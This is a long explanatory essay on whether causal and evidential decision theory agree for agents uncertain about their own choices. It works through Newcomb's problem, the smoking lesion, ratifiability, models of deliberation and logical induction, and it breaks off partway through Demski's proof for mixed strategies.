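# Whether causal and evidential decision theory agree for agents that are uncertain about their own reasoning

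## The two theories and what it would mean for them to agree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The standard answer is that it should maximize expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the act, and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest sum. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) interpret this "if" differently. EDT rates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken the act, while CDT rates an act by what the act would bring about.

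The two theories give the same advice for most choices. They disagree in certain unusual problems, the most famous of which involves a predictor and two boxes. Philosophers have argued over that problem for more than fifty years without agreeing which theory is right. In 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, began to argue that the theories disagree for fewer agents than either side supposes. He argues that they agree for an agent that predicts itself well, regards all of its acts as possible, and makes choices that it would stand by once it knew them (philosophers call such choices ratifiable). He later collected his posts on the subject under the title *CDT=EDT?*, and the thesis is known by that name.

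### Two expectations

Write U for utility, A for the agent's act, and a for some particular act open to it. The conditional expectation of a, which EDT maximizes, is

edt(a) = E(U | A=a).

To compute it, the agent updates its whole picture of the world on the news that it takes a. The causal expectation of a, which CDT maximizes, is

cdt(a) = E(U | do(A=a)).

Here the agent supposes that an outside intervention sets its act to a, while everything the act does not influence stays the same. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure as finding the node that stands for the agent's act, cutting the arrows leading into it, setting the node to a, and following the consequences forward through the graph.

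In ordinary cases the cutting makes no difference. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Her conditional expectation is therefore 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. If studying is correlated with passing only because studying helps, an intervention that made her study would raise her chances by the same amount, so the causal expectations are also 0.1 and −0.6.

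The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard counterexample in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The night before, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Suppose the forecast is 99% likely to be correct whichever act the agent takes, utility is money, and before choosing, the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the proposition that it will one-box.

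For the conditional expectations, each act counts as evidence about the box:

edt(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

edt(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal expectations, the agent needs the probability that the million is in the box now, since nothing it does can move the money. That probability is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, and it is the same for both acts:

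cdt(one-box) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000

cdt(two-box) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

| Act | Conditional expectation | Causal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $108,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $109,000 |

So EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two. Neither verdict hangs on the particular numbers. Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 in the causal column whatever the agent believes about the box. In the conditional column one-boxing wins as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. (Schwarz works the problem in pounds with a 95% predictor and gets £950,000 against £51,000.)

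The probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices affect the causal expectations but not the evidential ones. If q is its probability of one-boxing, the two theories' expectations differ by $980,000 × (1 − q) for one-boxing and by $980,000 × q for two-boxing. An agent that is nearly certain that it will two-box therefore gets nearly the same figure for two-boxing from both theories. Almost all of the disagreement is about the value of the act it does not expect to take, which is one reason acts of low probability come up so often in this debate.

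One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether past results are a reason to take one box. One-boxers argue that they are, because people who took one box almost always left with a million dollars, while people who took both mostly left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. Schwarz adds a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. She would signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without seeing the signal. On the two-boxers' view, the greater wealth of one-boxers doesn't show that taking one box makes people richer, just as the greater average wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that buying a business-class ticket makes people rich.

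### Why an unobserved cause is needed

A small causal network shows what produces the gap. Its nodes are C, a condition in place before the choice; A, the act; and U, the payoff. Arrows run from C to A, from C to U, and from A to U. In Newcomb's problem, C is the state of the agent that the predictor examined. That state disposes the agent towards one act or the other and, through the predictor, determines what is in the box.

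Both theories average the payoff over the possible values c of C, and they differ only in the weights:

edt(a) = Σ P(c | A=a) × E(U | A=a, C=c)

cdt(a) = Σ P(c) × E(U | A=a, C=c)

Conditioning on the act leaves the arrow from C to A in place, so the act is evidence about C and the weights shift. Intervening cuts that arrow, and the weights remain what they were. Subtracting one line from the other gives

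edt(a) − cdt(a) = Σ [P(c | A=a) − P(c)] × E(U | A=a, C=c).

For one-boxing this is (0.99 − 0.108) × $1,000,000, or $882,000, the difference between the two entries in the top row of the table.

The formula also shows when the gap must be zero. If C does not influence the act, the agent learns nothing about C from the act, and every bracket is zero. If C affects the payoff only through the act, the payoff term is the same for every c, and the whole expression is zero because the brackets sum to zero. If the agent has already observed C, one value of C has probability 1 and learning the act cannot change that, so every bracket is again zero. For example, suppose the agent knew which state the predictor had seen in it. If it was the "one-box" state, both theories would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000; if it was the "two-box" state, the figures would be $0 and $1,000.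 EDT would then recommend two-boxing, as CDT does.

Demski makes the general point in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* that the theories cannot differ if an agent observes all the direct causes of its decision. Anyone arguing for one theory over the other therefore has to assume that the agent doesn't observe some direct cause. He also objects that informal comparisons often use a causal model for CDT and a table of probabilities for EDT without checking that the probabilities could have come from the model. Doing both calculations on one network, as above, avoids this problem.

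The two theories can disagree even without a predictor. Schwarz describes two prisoners who reason so much alike that each is 80% confident that the other will choose as he does. A prisoner who confesses serves five years if his partner also confesses and none if his partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent serves eight years if his partner confesses and one year if his partner also stays silent. The expected sentence is 4 years conditional on confessing and 2.4 years conditional on staying silent, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing because that shortens the sentence whatever the partner does. The hidden C in this case is whatever the two prisoners have in common.

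### Uncertainty about one's own reasoning

An agent may have to act while uncertain about its own choice, as the 0.1 in the example reflects, even when its information already determines that choice. Suppose the agent is a computer program with a deadline and a copy of its own source code. Its code and observations together determine what it will do, and it has both. But it can't find out in advance by running the code to the end, because deliberating already consists of running the code. A simulated run would take at least as long as the real one and would contain a simulation of its own.

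This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the computer's output because a coin toss we did not see determined its input, or because we have not worked through the program, which might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We would have to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but we could resolve the second by reasoning alone.

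Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. By the same law, the program with its own source code must give probability 1 to the act it will take and probability 0 to all the others, however long it would take to calculate which act that is. A theory of agents that are unsure of their own choices has to relax the law in some cases.

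Garrabrant and colleagues relax it by treating probabilities as prices. For each mathematical sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence probability 0.5 on some day will buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. The reasoner revises its prices as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy (one that a program can generate in polynomial time) can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount. The idea comes from the Dutch book test, under which a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A logical inductor may lose some money in that way, as long as no efficient trader can profit from it without limit.

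This forces good beliefs about, for example, a sequence of theorems that are easy to write down but very slow to prove. A trader could wait until the price of the current theorem falls below, say, 95 cents, buy a share, hold it until the proof arrives, collect the dollar, and start again. If the price fell that low infinitely often, the trader would make at least 5 cents each time and its winnings would have no limit. The criterion forbids this, so from some point on the inductor must price the theorems at 95 cents or more, often long before anyone could prove them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, stresses that this single criterion implies the other desired properties.

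Two of those properties matter for the thesis, and the first is calibration. Suppose a program can efficiently list a sequence of sentences that deduction will eventually settle, and the inductor gives infinitely many of them a probability near 80%. If the proportion of true sentences in that group approaches a limit, the limit is about 80%.

The second is accurate knowledge of its own probabilities. The inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, such as "on day n this other sentence will have a probability above 0.7". Over any efficiently listed sequence of such sentences, it comes to assign nearly 1 to those that are true by at least a small margin and nearly 0 to those that are false by at least a small margin. Both the error and the margin shrink towards zero. This holds even when a sentence refers to its own probability. Garrabrant and colleagues consider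 a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 0.8 on day n. The sentence would be false if the inductor confidently believed it and true if the inductor confidently disbelieved it. Its probability settles so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall.

An agent that chooses by comparing expectations taken from such a market will know those expectations closely, but it may still not know what it is about to do. When two acts have nearly equal expectations, a tiny error about the prices is enough to keep the agent from knowing which is higher.

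These guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and do not apply to a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm does not make decisions, so turning it into an agent requires adding a rule that turns probabilities into acts, as Demski does with the agents he calls LIEDT and LICDT.

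### Acts of probability zero

The probability of X given that the agent takes a is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a:

P(X | A=a) = P(X and A=a) / P(A=a).

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, both numbers on the right are zero, so the ratio is undefined, and so is edt(a). Soares and Fallenstein raise this as an objection to EDT. Given an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, every act except one has probability zero, and EDT cannot compare that one act with its alternatives.

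CDT does not have this particular difficulty, because an intervention sets the act whatever its probability was. A Newcomb agent that is certain to two-box gives the full box a probability of 0.01, so cdt(one-box) is $10,000 and cdt(two-box) is $11,000. It has no edt(one-box) at all. (Soares and Fallenstein find a different fault in CDT, which is that nobody has explained how to draw a causal graph in which the act of a physical machine, made of many transistors, is a single node.)

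The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each act with at least some small probability epsilon. With epsilon at 0.01, an agent that prefers two boxes still takes one box at least once in a hundred such choices on average. To explore, the agent can consult a random number or follow a rule that Demski describes in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a later post in which he moves away from the thesis. Under that rule, an agent more than 1 − epsilon confident that it will take a particular act must take a different one.

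Exploration keeps the denominator above zero, so that every conditional expectation exists, and it gives an agent that learns from experience some instances of each act to learn from. Only the second effect helps CDT when the causal structure is still unknown; an agent that already has the right causal graph can compute cdt(a) without ever trying a. Soares and Fallenstein regard uncertainty introduced for this purpose as an unsatisfactory patch. If an agent takes an act only when the agent malfunctions, conditioning on the act also conditions on the malfunction, which makes the act look worse than it is.

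In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski concedes that each of his arguments for the thesis seems to assume that acts have nonzero probability, either because the agent explores or because it can never rule an act out before deciding.

### Equal expectations and equal choices

In his introduction to *CDT=EDT?*, Demski recalls that in mid-2017 he began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality. He came to reject all the arguments that had seemed to favour CDT, and found that EDT did not always behave in Newcomb's problem as people claimed. He then developed arguments that the two were "the same decision theory" in "the cases which (I claimed) should be of primary interest". His thesis is limited to those cases. Nobody denies that the two theories' figures differ for some causal networks and probabilities, as in the table above.

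Demski also uses "CDT" more broadly than most philosophers do. He applies it to any theory that rates acts using counterfactual suppositions, whether or not those suppositions are based on physical causation. For instance, one might hold that the predictor's forecast and the agent's act are results of the same computation, so supposing a different act means supposing a different forecast. In the example, cdt(one-box) could then be $990,000, and the theory would still be a CDT in Demski's sense.

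The two theories can therefore agree in either of two ways, so their agreement alone does not determine what to do in Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows itself so well that its act gives it no new evidence about C, the conditional expectations change to match the physical-causal ones, and both theories recommend two boxes. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* takes this approach, and Demski accepts there that the shared answer will tend to be two-boxing when the predictor is imperfect. If instead the counterfactuals must match the conditional probabilities, the causal expectations change to match the conditional ones, and both theories recommend one box.

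The claim also has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, equality of expectations, is that cdt(a) = edt(a) for every act with nonzero probability. The stronger, equality of choices, is that both theories recommend the same acts. When every available act has nonzero probability, equal expectations imply equal choices, since both theories choose the act with the highest expectation. Within a single problem, however, equal choices do not imply equal expectations. If a predictor is right 50.04% of the time, edt(one-box) is $500,400 and edt(two-box) is $500,600, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. But for an agent that assigns probability 0.1 to one-boxing, the causal expectations are $499,680 for one-boxing and $500,680 for two-boxing.

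When an act has probability zero, the two theories can have equal expectations in the sense the weaker claim requires and still recommend different choices. For the earlier agent that is certain to two-box against a 99% predictor, both theories value two-boxing at $11,000. The weaker claim requires nothing more, because one-boxing has probability zero. CDT values one-boxing at $10,000, so it approves of two-boxing. A defender of EDT might use the predictor's record with other people to fill in the missing value for one-boxing, arrive at $990,000, and reject two-boxing.

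## How self-knowledge removes the difference: the philosophers' arguments

The argument that self-knowledge makes the two theories agree is older than Demski's posts. In the early 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey wanted to keep EDT but thought that a rational agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They argued that EDT also recommends taking both boxes once the agent knows its own mind. The theories differ only if the act is evidence about some unobserved condition C. In Eells and Jeffrey's view, an agent that already knows the beliefs and desires from which it acts learns nothing more about C from the act.

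### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The usual example concerns smoking. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher argued for taking seriously the hypothesis that a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, while smoking does no harm. (Many versions replace the gene with a brain lesion, hence the name "smoking lesion".) A smoker who believes this has no medical reason to quit, since quitting would not change her genes. But smoking is evidence that she has the gene, so EDT seems to advise her to quit.

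Jeffrey's *Chapter 4: Decision* supplies numbers. The smoker gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad form. People with the bad form continue to smoke 90% of the time and get cancer 20% of the time. For people with the good form the figures are 50% and 1%. Among people with the same form, smokers and quitters get cancer equally often. Her probabilities of cancer are then

P(cancer | smoke) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.093

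P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.025

Suppose smoking is worth 100 without cancer and 1 with it, and quitting is worth 95 without cancer and 0 with it. These values give the differences Jeffrey reports. EDT then recommends quitting, which has an expected value of 92.6, compared with 90.8 for smoking. CDT uses the same 6.7% chance of cancer for both acts and recommends smoking, at 93.4 compared with 88.6 for quitting.

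Now suppose that the gene affects smoking only by producing a craving, which the smoker can feel. The craving occurs in 90% of people with the bad form and 10% of people with the good form. Whichever form they have, 95% of people with the craving continue to smoke, as do 45% of people without it. (Overall, 90% of people with the bad form and 50% of people with the good form continue to smoke, as in Jeffrey's example.) If she feels the craving, her probability of having the bad form rises from 30% to 79%. But whether she then smokes does not change that probability, because people with the craving smoke equally often with either form. Her chance of cancer is 16.1% whether she smokes or quits.

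| What the smoker knows | edt(smoke) | edt(quit) | cdt(smoke) | cdt(quit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her craving | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 88.6 |
| That she has the craving | 84.1 | 79.7 | 84.1 | 79.7 |
| That she does not have it | 98.2 | 93.2 | 98.2 | 93.2 |

Whatever she finds when she attends to her craving, the two theories agree and recommend smoking. The craving screens off the act from the gene. (A real craving would also change how much she values a cigarette, but that would not affect the screening off.)

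Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imaginary agent that feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the million is in the box. Most agents feel no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition T describing its own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023) sets out the steps in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. A common cause C can influence a rational agent's act a only through its beliefs and desires, so P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C). If the agent knows T, then a and C are independent for it, so the act is no evidence about C. C is the only link between the act and the cancer, or between the act and the contents of the box, so the act is no evidence about those either.

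Eells also had to rule out the possibility that C changes the agent's decision rule without changing its beliefs or desires. He assumed that the agent would consider such an effect insignificant compared with its training, its genetic make-up and whatever else makes it rational. So the defence depends both on introspection and on what the agent believes about the sources of its own behaviour.

### Supposing that one has already decided

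Jeffrey's version does not mention common causes. He asked the agent to evaluate its acts on the supposition that it has finished deliberating. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes the rule from the 1983 edition of Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Write a* for the decision to do a. The act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

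E(U | a*, A=a) ≥ E(U | a*, A=b).

The right-hand side is defined only if an agent can decide on a and then do b. If deciding on an act were the same as doing it, the condition "a* and A=b" would have probability zero and the expectation would be undefined. Jeffrey therefore treats the decision as a separate, earlier event, and allows a small chance that something, such as a stroke, prevents the agent from carrying it out. A change of mind does not count, because a* is the agent's final decision.

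In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, suppose that the predictor forecast the decision and that slips in carrying it out have nothing to do with the forecast. The conditional expectations are then:

| Decision | Agent then takes one box | Agent then takes both |
|---|---|---|
| To take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| To take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that has decided on one box would do $1,000 better by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided on both boxes has no such reason to change. But an agent that applied ordinary EDT to the decisions themselves would compare $990,000 with $11,000 and decide on one box. Jeffrey's rule forbids that comparison, so Sobel calls the rule a revision of EDT rather than a defence of it.

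Which choice the rule permits also depends on what causes the slips. Bas van Fraassen suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. In Sobel's version, two prisoners who both confess serve four years each, and two who both stay silent serve one. If a prisoner has decided to confess but learns that he will stay silent after all, he should expect his partner to slip too, and so expect to serve one year instead of four. This makes staying silent ratifiable instead of confessing. The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the slips as well as the decisions. For someone who has decided to take both boxes, taking one by accident would be worth $990,000, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right in van Fraassen's case, and he gave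 up the doctrine. Sobel doubts that the case is plausible, since both prisoners are unlikely to have a stroke at once, but he accepts that it is possible.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, objects instead that defining ratifiability precisely requires first dividing the world into acts and states that the acts do not influence. That division takes causal judgment, and an agent that has made it could simply calculate cdt(a) from it.

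### Deliberation step by step

Eells and Jeffrey both describe what an agent believes at the end of deliberation, but it is less clear how the agent comes to believe it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls this the most glaring gap in their argument. Skyrms had earlier proposed a way to fill it. In his account, the agent begins with a probability for each of its acts (some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such probabilities). These probabilities affect how likely it thinks the box is to be full. The agent then compares the expectations of its acts. Because it knows that it follows EDT, the result is evidence about what it will do, so it becomes more confident that it will choose the act that currently has the highest expectation. This changes its other beliefs, and it compares the acts again.

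Let q be the agent's probability of two-boxing, and let D be the amount by which one-boxing raises the probability of the million:

D = P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box)

edt(two-box) − edt(one-box) = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × D

In Newcomb's problem, let D be how much more probable it is that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box than if it takes two. Evidential decision theory favours two-boxing when D is below 0.001. According to the tickle defence, deliberation reduces D as the agent learns about its own attitudes. If deliberation instead leaves D at 0.98, the agent's probability of two-boxing falls towards zero and it takes one box.

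Jeffrey illustrates how this might happen with an urn that contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The urn represents the agent's disposition, and the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast are separate draws from it. At first the agent considers every proportion equally likely, so drawing a "2" suggests that the urn contains many "2"s, and D is 1/3. As the agent learns the proportion, one draw becomes weaker evidence about the other. After t units of deliberation D is 1/(t + 3), so the agent prefers taking both boxes once t passes 997.

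Skyrms instead assumed that D changes continuously with q and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. This seemed a fair reading of Eells and Jeffrey, who had both written as if an agent that is about to act is nearly certain what it will do. But the assumption does not always lead to two-boxing. For example, let D = 3.92 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.98 when the agent is evenly undecided. One-boxing is then ahead, so q falls, and D falls with it until D reaches 0.001 at a q of about 0.00026. There the two acts have equal expectations and deliberation stops. If q fell any further, two-boxing would be ahead and q would rise again, so this point is stable. Only an agent that starts out at least about 99.97% sure of two-boxing avoids ending up there.

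Skyrms, quoted by Huttegger, writes that an agent at this resting point is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The agent is almost sure it will take one box, and EDT permits either act because the two acts have equal expectations. CDT still forbids one-boxing, so the theories disagree.

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, replied with another model. According to Huttegger, it keeps Skyrms's assumption about D but changes how the agent revises q, adding an urgency to act that steers the agent away from indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or dawdle is not part of the preferences EDT uses, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would favour two boxes over one.

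### Huttegger's model

Huttegger drops the assumption that D depends on q. He argues that it wrongly equates the end of deliberation with certainty about the act, since an agent might learn everything it can from its attitudes and finish deliberating while still undecided. In his models, D shrinks as deliberation goes on, regardless of q, and stays at zero once it gets there. He keeps Skyrms's rule that q moves towards the act with the higher conditional expectation.

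The simpler of his models assumes that P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) always add up to 1. Call P(full | two-box) y, so that D = 1 − 2y. The agent's state is a point in a square, with q on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. When y is 0 (the bottom edge), the agent considers the predictor perfect, and q moves left towards one-boxing. When y is 1 (the top edge), the agent considers the predictor always wrong, and q moves right. When y is 1/2, D is zero and the act is no evidence about the box, so q moves right because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Meanwhile y moves towards 1/2. Every path that starts inside the square therefore ends at the middle of the right-hand edge, where the agent is certain to take both boxes.

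An example shows why the agent no longer gets stuck. Suppose that D starts at 0.98 and shrinks as 0.98 × e^(−t), and that the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) changes at the rate 0.001 − D, the lead of two-boxing in millions of dollars. If the agent starts evenly undecided, it first leans towards one-boxing, and q falls to 0.27 by about t = 6.9, when D reaches 0.001 and the expectations are equal. The agent would stop there in Skyrms's model, but in Huttegger's D keeps shrinking, so two-boxing moves ahead and q begins to rise. Because the lead is never more than $1,000, q rises slowly and returns to 0.5 only at t = 980. But if the agent had to act at t = 100, EDT would already recommend both boxes, even though the agent would give itself only a 29% chance of taking them.

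Huttegger adds that Skyrms's indecision is fragile. Even if the agent did stop thinking when the expectations were equal, a slight further fall in D would put two-boxing ahead and restart the process.

The end of the path in the square is odd, however. The agent is certain to take both boxes and began by trusting the predictor, yet it thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. Both theories then value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Huttegger traces the oddity to the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. In a second model they vary separately, so that the square becomes a cube. If he also stipulates that an agent certain of two-boxing grows certain that the box is empty, every path from the inside ends with both theories valuing one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000. (One-boxing has probability zero at that point, so he uses the value that its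 conditional expectation approaches.)

Once the agent stops treating its act as evidence about what the opaque box contains, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff in either model. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent's beliefs about its contents don't affect which choice is better.

### Problems in which no act is always better

Removing the evidence is not enough when the best act depends on the state of the world. Sobel describes a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN!!!" when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he will go for some if and only if the signal influences him. Going is therefore evidence that there is popcorn.

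Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance of popcorn overall and a 95% chance if he goes. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −2 with popcorn and 0 without. The conditional expectation of going is 9 and that of staying is close to 0, while the causal expectations are −9 and −0.1. If he deliberates by EDT, he becomes confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end he may think popcorn 95% likely whether or not he goes. His act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, so each act's conditional and causal expectations are equal, and both theories recommend going. But he reached this belief only by planning to go, and Sobel insists that the sensible course was to stay in his seat. Had he deliberated by CDT from the same starting beliefs, he would have stayed.

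Khan finds a similar failure when she applies Huttegger's approach to a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether Tereza will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will wait for her in the city he predicted. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. If the prediction is 99% reliable, edt(stay) is 0.1 and edt(flee) is −0.9, so EDT recommends staying. CDT gives no stable recommendation, because once she is confident that she will do one act, the other looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, and Schwarz notes that rules based on ratifiability often give no recommendation in troublesome cases. In causal theorists' models of deliberation, she ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half.

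In Khan's version of the model, Tereza's probability that Death is in Aleppo starts at 0.01 given that she stays and 0.99 given that she flees. If these two probabilities move towards each other at equal speed, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she becomes certain to stay. She would become certain to flee if the two starting probabilities added up to less than 0.9. She reaches the causal theorists' indecision only if her deliberation follows a very particular route. When she does become certain to stay, she still gives Death an even chance of being in Aleppo, which is hard to reconcile with her original trust in his predictions.

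Skyrms proves a more general limit, using a "nice demon" that rewards an agent for doing what the demon predicted. Act 1 yields 1 if the demon predicted it, Act 2 yields 2 if the demon predicted it, and either act yields nothing if the prediction was wrong. The agent is certain that the demon is right and 90% confident that it will choose Act 1. The conditional expectations of Acts 1 and 2 are then 1 and 2, while the causal expectations are 0.9 and 0.2, so evidential theory favors Act 2 and causal theory favors Act 1. For deliberation to remove this disagreement, the agent would have to start doubting the demon. But then a bettor could get a bet from the agent for free that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and later sell it back at a positive price, guaranteeing the agent a loss (a Dutch book). So no coherent and continuous way of deliberating makes the theories agree from every starting point.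 Skyrms allows that a defender might reply by excluding such starting beliefs.

His reasoning also counts against Huttegger's square. The agent in the square starts 99% confident that the forecast is correct and ends 50% confident. A bettor who knew this could charge the agent 99 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the forecast is correct, then buy it back for 50 cents. Huttegger's cube avoids this loss when the agent ends up certain that the box is empty.

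### What the agent must know about itself

David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise agents who cannot tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Robots that smoke but cannot observe their own motives raise the same difficulty. Huttegger replies that one should compare the best versions of two theories, and that any agent needs access, possibly unconscious, to its own beliefs and desires to apply EDT at all.

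Huttegger accepts that his argument has a limit. He says that an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule that it considers correct. An agent that believes the predictor knows more than it does about how it makes decisions also believes that something else influences its choice. Its metatickle may then fail to screen off the act, and EDT may still recommend one box. Huttegger concludes that the theories conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. He adds that even CDT leaves such an agent in an uncomfortable position, since the agent does not believe that its reasons alone determine what it does.

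The limit is tight in Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has learned everything it can about its own motives, EDT still recommends taking one box if the agent expects the predictor to be more than 50.05% accurate. The threshold would be 55% if the transparent box held $100,000. So the agent doesn't need to know everything the predictor knows, but for EDT to agree with CDT, the predictor's additional knowledge must be almost useless for predicting the act. The standard story doesn't guarantee this, because it specifies how reliable the predictor is but not whether the agent could have found the same evidence by introspection.

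Some philosophers avoid the problem by following Frank Ramsey, who held that an agent's present choice never gives that agent evidence about the past. EDT and CDT would then agree in Newcomb's problem whatever the predictor knew. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, rejects Ramsey's view as implausible and unmotivated, because an agent's initial beliefs about what it will do can reasonably draw on evidence about the past.

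Too much self-knowledge is also a problem for the tickle defence. Skyrms points out that an agent that knows it will maximize causal expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, must be certain from the start that it will take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on it is undefined. For EDT to compare the two acts under the tickle defence, the agent must remain slightly unsure what it will do, and its uncertainty must come from something the predictor cannot foresee either. A random device whose odds the agent knows would meet both conditions, and Demski's theorem about mixed strategies relies on the same idea.

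## A proof for agents that know their own mixed strategy

In 2017 Demski based a short theorem on this idea in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. It concerns an agent that chooses a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for its acts, and lets chance pick the act. If the agent knows which probabilities it has chosen, it learns nothing more from the act about why it chose them, or about a predictor that studied it beforehand. Demski regards the proof as a version of the tickle defence in which knowledge of the strategy takes the place of the smoker's craving.

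### The network and the assumptions

The causal network has a node D for the strategy and a node A for the act. One value of D might be "take one box with probability 0.01 and both boxes with probability 0.99". Arrows run into D from whatever shaped the agent's choice of strategy, such as its character or program. The agent may be unable to observe any of these causes, and they may also affect the payoff U by other routes, for instance through a predictor that examined them. The only arrow into A comes from D, and A in turn affects U.

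Demski makes four assumptions about an agent in this network:

- Maximization: the agent gives an act more than a small minimum probability, epsilon, only if no other act has a higher expectation. An EDT agent compares conditional expectations and a CDT agent compares causal ones.
- Exploration: every act has a probability of at least epsilon, so that every conditional expectation exists.
- Ratifiability: when the agent works out these expectations, it already knows which strategy it will select.
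- Implementability: D is the only direct cause of A.

The ratifiability assumption is weaker than Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's agent evaluates its options as if it had settled on one act, and in problems like Death in Damascus no act looks best once the agent has settled on it. Demski's agent needs to know only the probabilities of its acts. It might learn them from its source code or from experience of similar choices, or its decision rule might search for a strategy that the agent would keep once it knew what its strategy was. Demski adds that causal decision theorists can't easily reject the assumption, because they have used ratifiability to repair their own theory.

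Some support comes from machine learning. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that certain programs that learn a value for each act and choose by comparing these values can settle only on ratifiable policies. The result doesn't show that these programs do well, since they may fail to settle on the best policy.

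### The proof

Let x be a full description of everything that the act does not influence, including the hidden causes, the prediction and the contents of the boxes. For an agent that knows its strategy d, the two expectations are

edt(a) = Σ P(x | A=a, D=d) × E(U | A=a, D=d, X=x)

cdt(a) = Σ P(x | D=d) × E(U | A=a, D=d, X=x)

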